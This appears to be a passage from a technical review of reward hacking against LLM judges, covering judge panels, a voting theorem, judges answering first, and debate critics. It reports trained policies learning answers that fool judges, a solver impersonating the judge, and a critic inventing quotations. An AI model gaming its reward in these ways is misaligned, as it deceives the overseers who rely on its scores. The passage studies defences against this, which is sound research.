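Random rotation would accept $(0.906 + 0.568 + 0.918)/3$, or about 80%, of the trained policy's wrong answers. Requiring all three judges to agree reduces this to 55% (65% on average over three runs), which is barely better than using the Llama judge alone. If the judges' errors had been independent, it would have been 47%. Majority voting would do worse than rotation here. The correlations Zhou reports imply that it would accept about 88% of the wrong answers, because two of the three judges each accept over 90% of them.

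The last column matters more for training, because GRPO learns from differences between responses. After training, every judge and rule in the table favored correct answers by less than nine points. The unanimous panel accepted fewer wrong answers mainly because it accepted fewer answers overall.

Training created much of this shared weakness. Of 255 wrong answers that all three judges newly accepted, 117 were on problems where none of them had accepted the policy's earlier answer. A panel did much better on computer programs that a policy wrote without training against any judge. Three judges individually accepted 26%, 45% and 60% of the wrong programs, but only 16% were accepted by all three.

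### What voting rules can't reject

Zhou also proves that a wide class of voting rules must fail under certain conditions. The proof assumes that all the judges respond to one signal $s$, which stands for how plausible a wrong answer looks. Judge $i$ accepts the answer with probability $q_i(s)$, which never falls as $s$ rises, and for a given $s$ the judges decide independently. The voting rule must be *monotone*, meaning that one more vote to accept can never turn an acceptance into a rejection. It must also accept whenever every judge does. The panel's chance of accepting the answer, $h(s)$, then never falls as $s$ rises, and

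$$h(s) \ge \prod_i q_i(s)$$

If an answer is plausible enough that each of three judges accepts it 95% of the time, a panel that requires unanimity still accepts it at least $0.95^3$, or 86%, of the time. If the policy makes wrong answers still more plausible, each judge's acceptance rate $q_i$ approaches 1, and so does the panel's. Majority voting and unanimity are both monotone. Random rotation's acceptance rate also rises with each $q_i$, because it is the average of the $q_i$.

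The theorem depends mainly on the assumption of a single signal. If one judge mainly checks the arithmetic and another checks whether the answer addresses the question, a more plausible style might not satisfy both, and a panel could keep rejecting what one judge accepts. The theorem also allows a panel to be better than a single judge at a given moment. It only rules out that a panel can permanently avoid errors that every judge comes to accept.

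Zhou tested this by using the unanimous verdict of the three judges as the training reward. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. The false-positive rate of Qwen3-14B, a larger judge not used in training, also rose, from 56% to 85%. The policy had apparently learned to write answers that judges in general accept, which a panel is meant to prevent. These figures are averages over three runs with 128 test problems, and Qwen3-14B is from the same model family as one of the panel's judges.

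Rubric judges may share fewer errors than Zhou's judges, which were given only the problem and the proposed answer. If a criterion states the correct dose, every judge can check the answer against it. A vague criterion, such as "clearly explains the risks," gives judges little more to check against than Zhou's judges had.

### Panels as the reward in rubric training

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used panels of two judges to train a 4-billion-parameter policy on the medical and science rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards*. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating. They tried plain averaging and two refinements. One refinement used the probabilities that each judge assigned to the possible ratings and gave more weight to the more confident judge. The other dropped responses on which the judges strongly disagreed, by replacing their reward with the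 average reward of the remaining responses in the group, which makes their advantage zero.

Suppose two judges rate a response 5 and 2 out of 5. Plain averaging gives it 3.5, which may still beat the other responses in its group. If such responses are dropped from training instead, a trick that fools only one judge earns no reward, but training doesn't discourage it either. Dropping them also discards cases where one judge correctly notices a danger that the other missed.

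The table shows scores on the English part of HealthBench, on a 100-point scale. The untrained policy scored 25.7.

| Judges | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | alone | 29.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | alone | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | alone | 33.9 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | plain average | 30.7 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | plain average, dropping disagreements | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | weighted by confidence | 33.0 |
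| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | weighted by confidence, dropping disagreements | 36.4 |

Simply averaging two judges' scores did worse than using the better judge alone. Dropping the responses on which judges disagreed made both panels better than any single judge, and removed only about 5% of responses for the first panel. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with known answers, the best panel scored 41.2 and the best single judge 40.6. The difference was not statistically significant over five runs.

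The medical result is less certain than it looks. Liu, Harrington and colleagues chose the cutoff for disagreement by comparing scores on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, so part of the gain may be due to chance. Scores also varied widely between similar cutoffs. With Gemini and DeepSeek, a cutoff of 0.30 dropped 5% of responses and scored 33.0 on those prompts, while a cutoff of 0.35 dropped 2% and scored 27.3.LLM judges DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini scored 29.5 with a plain average and the same kind of dropping, well below either judge alone. GPT-4o-mini was also the test judge, but the best panel still ranked first when a model from another family regraded the responses.

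The study measured final quality, not whether a panel delays the fall of the gold score. One result suggests that the judges share a bias toward long answers. The untrained policy's answers averaged about 1,600 characters, and training with any one of four judges raised that average to between 3,000 and 4,700. Rotating those judges would probably have produced long answers too. Adding a length penalty to GPT-4o-mini's reward kept the average at about 1,800 characters without lowering the score.

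Other studies also found little or no benefit from panels. In *EvoLM* (2026), which trains language models with rubrics that evolve alongside them, training with a single judge gave a policy score of 69.3%, while five ways of combining five small judges gave 66.2% to 67.7%. The paper suggests that differences in how the judges use the scale blurred the signal, a problem that rotation with GRPO would partly avoid. The evaluation also used one of the five judges, Qwen3-1.7B, which may have favored the single-judge run. *OSReward* (2026) examined judges of AI agents that operate a computer. A majority vote of the best three cost several times as much as the best single judge but was only about one point more accurate, because the judges failed on the same difficult cases.

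Panels are more useful against a judge that fails by itself, such as by refusing to score medical questions or giving everything the same mark. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, in *RoPoLL*, prove that one such judge can distort an ordinary average without limit if scores are unbounded, whereas robust averages, of which the median is the simplest, tolerate failures in up to half the panel. With scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, the mean is 0.5 and the median is 0.3. When they deliberately corrupted 30% of the scores, three judges with 38 billion parameters in total outperformed the best single judge, which had 675 billion. Rotation lacks this protection because a broken judge determines the whole reward whenever it is used. But robust averages don't help when most of the panel is wrong in the same way.

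None of these studies rotated judges during training. Liu and colleagues, whose deceptive policy also scored well with a judge it had never trained against, list judge ensembles and updated prompts or rubrics as future work. In the closest experiment, Egashira and colleagues alternated a faulty checker with a perfect one, not with other faulty ones. A proper test would compare rotation with averaging the same judges and with using each judge alone, and would score all the policies with a judge from a different family than any of the training judges. By the calculation above, rotation should come close to averaging with a fraction of the compute. It would have to do better than averaging to show that changing judges itself protects the reward.

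### Having the judge answer first

If judges share errors because they all react to how convincing an answer looks, changing how they check the answer may help more than adding judges. Zhou first told the judge to solve the problem independently before scoring and to reject the answer when uncertain. The judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's, and counted a response as correct only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout.

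The improvement occurs because a judge that reaches its answer independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% on these problems. The 71.9% rate is far above that, so the policy's answer must have influenced the judge's solution.

Using a similar verdict as the training reward also prevented the hacking. In this version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer, and across three runs it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The method stopped the policy from getting more persuasive, but the policy's math accuracy stayed flat.

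The method needs a judge that can solve the problem. In a programming test, Zhou took 16 answers, chose the one the judge rated highest, and measured how far the judge's pass rate exceeded the true pass rate. Having an 8-billion-parameter judge write its own solution first reduced the excess from 38 to 23 percentage points. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the excess grew from 59 to 64 points.

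It also needs answers that a program can match exactly, and Zhou leaves open-ended responses to future work. A rubric judge could do something similar by listing acceptable warning signs for the toddler's fever before reading the response. The line "contact a doctor if you are worried" would then match nothing on the list. But the judge would still decide what counts as a match, and a judge that accepts loose paraphrases could also accept them when using its own list.

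### Training a critic against the policy

Debate training gives the judge an opposing argument to read. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested it on competition-style math problems. One model plays two roles, a solver that answers the problem and a critic that argues the answer is wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The solver's reward is the share $r$ of votes in its favor, and the critic's is $1 - r$. Training does not use the correct answers.

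Without a critic, the solver learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training it did this in about 90% of its answers. Accuracy peaked at 72.6%, then declined while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for many more steps. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without a critic. The steadier accuracy matters more than the two extra points when there is no gold score to monitor.

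The critic apparently has to learn along with the solver. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues got no better results with a fixed critic than with none. A critic in training is rewarded for finding flaws in the solver's latest answers, so it can learn to catch new shortcuts as the solver adopts them. Training the critic is closer to replacing leaked test items than rotating judges is, since rotation only reuses the same few judges.

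However, the critic can exploit the judge too. In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that a critic with no length limit won on almost every problem by writing long critiques, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but the critic still used bold type and capital letters to persuade the judge, and with a weaker judge it invented quotations. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that a critic may lie, because developers keep only the solver's first answer after training, but they worry that a word limit also cuts off valid objections.

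The weaker judge in that test could not reason before voting and had to respond in under fifty words. Letting the solver reply to the critique made this judge more reliable, and accuracy nearly matched that of the standard judge with a single critique. The extra reply made no difference with the standard judge. Debate also slows training, because only about half of each batch improves the solver's answers and Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable.

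All of these results come from problems with one correct answer. In rubric training, a critic could correct a judge's error by pointing out that "contact a doctor if you are worried" names no warning sign. It could also object to two pages of padding or a false claim about antibiotics, but a judge that marks only the listed criteria would have to ignore the objection.
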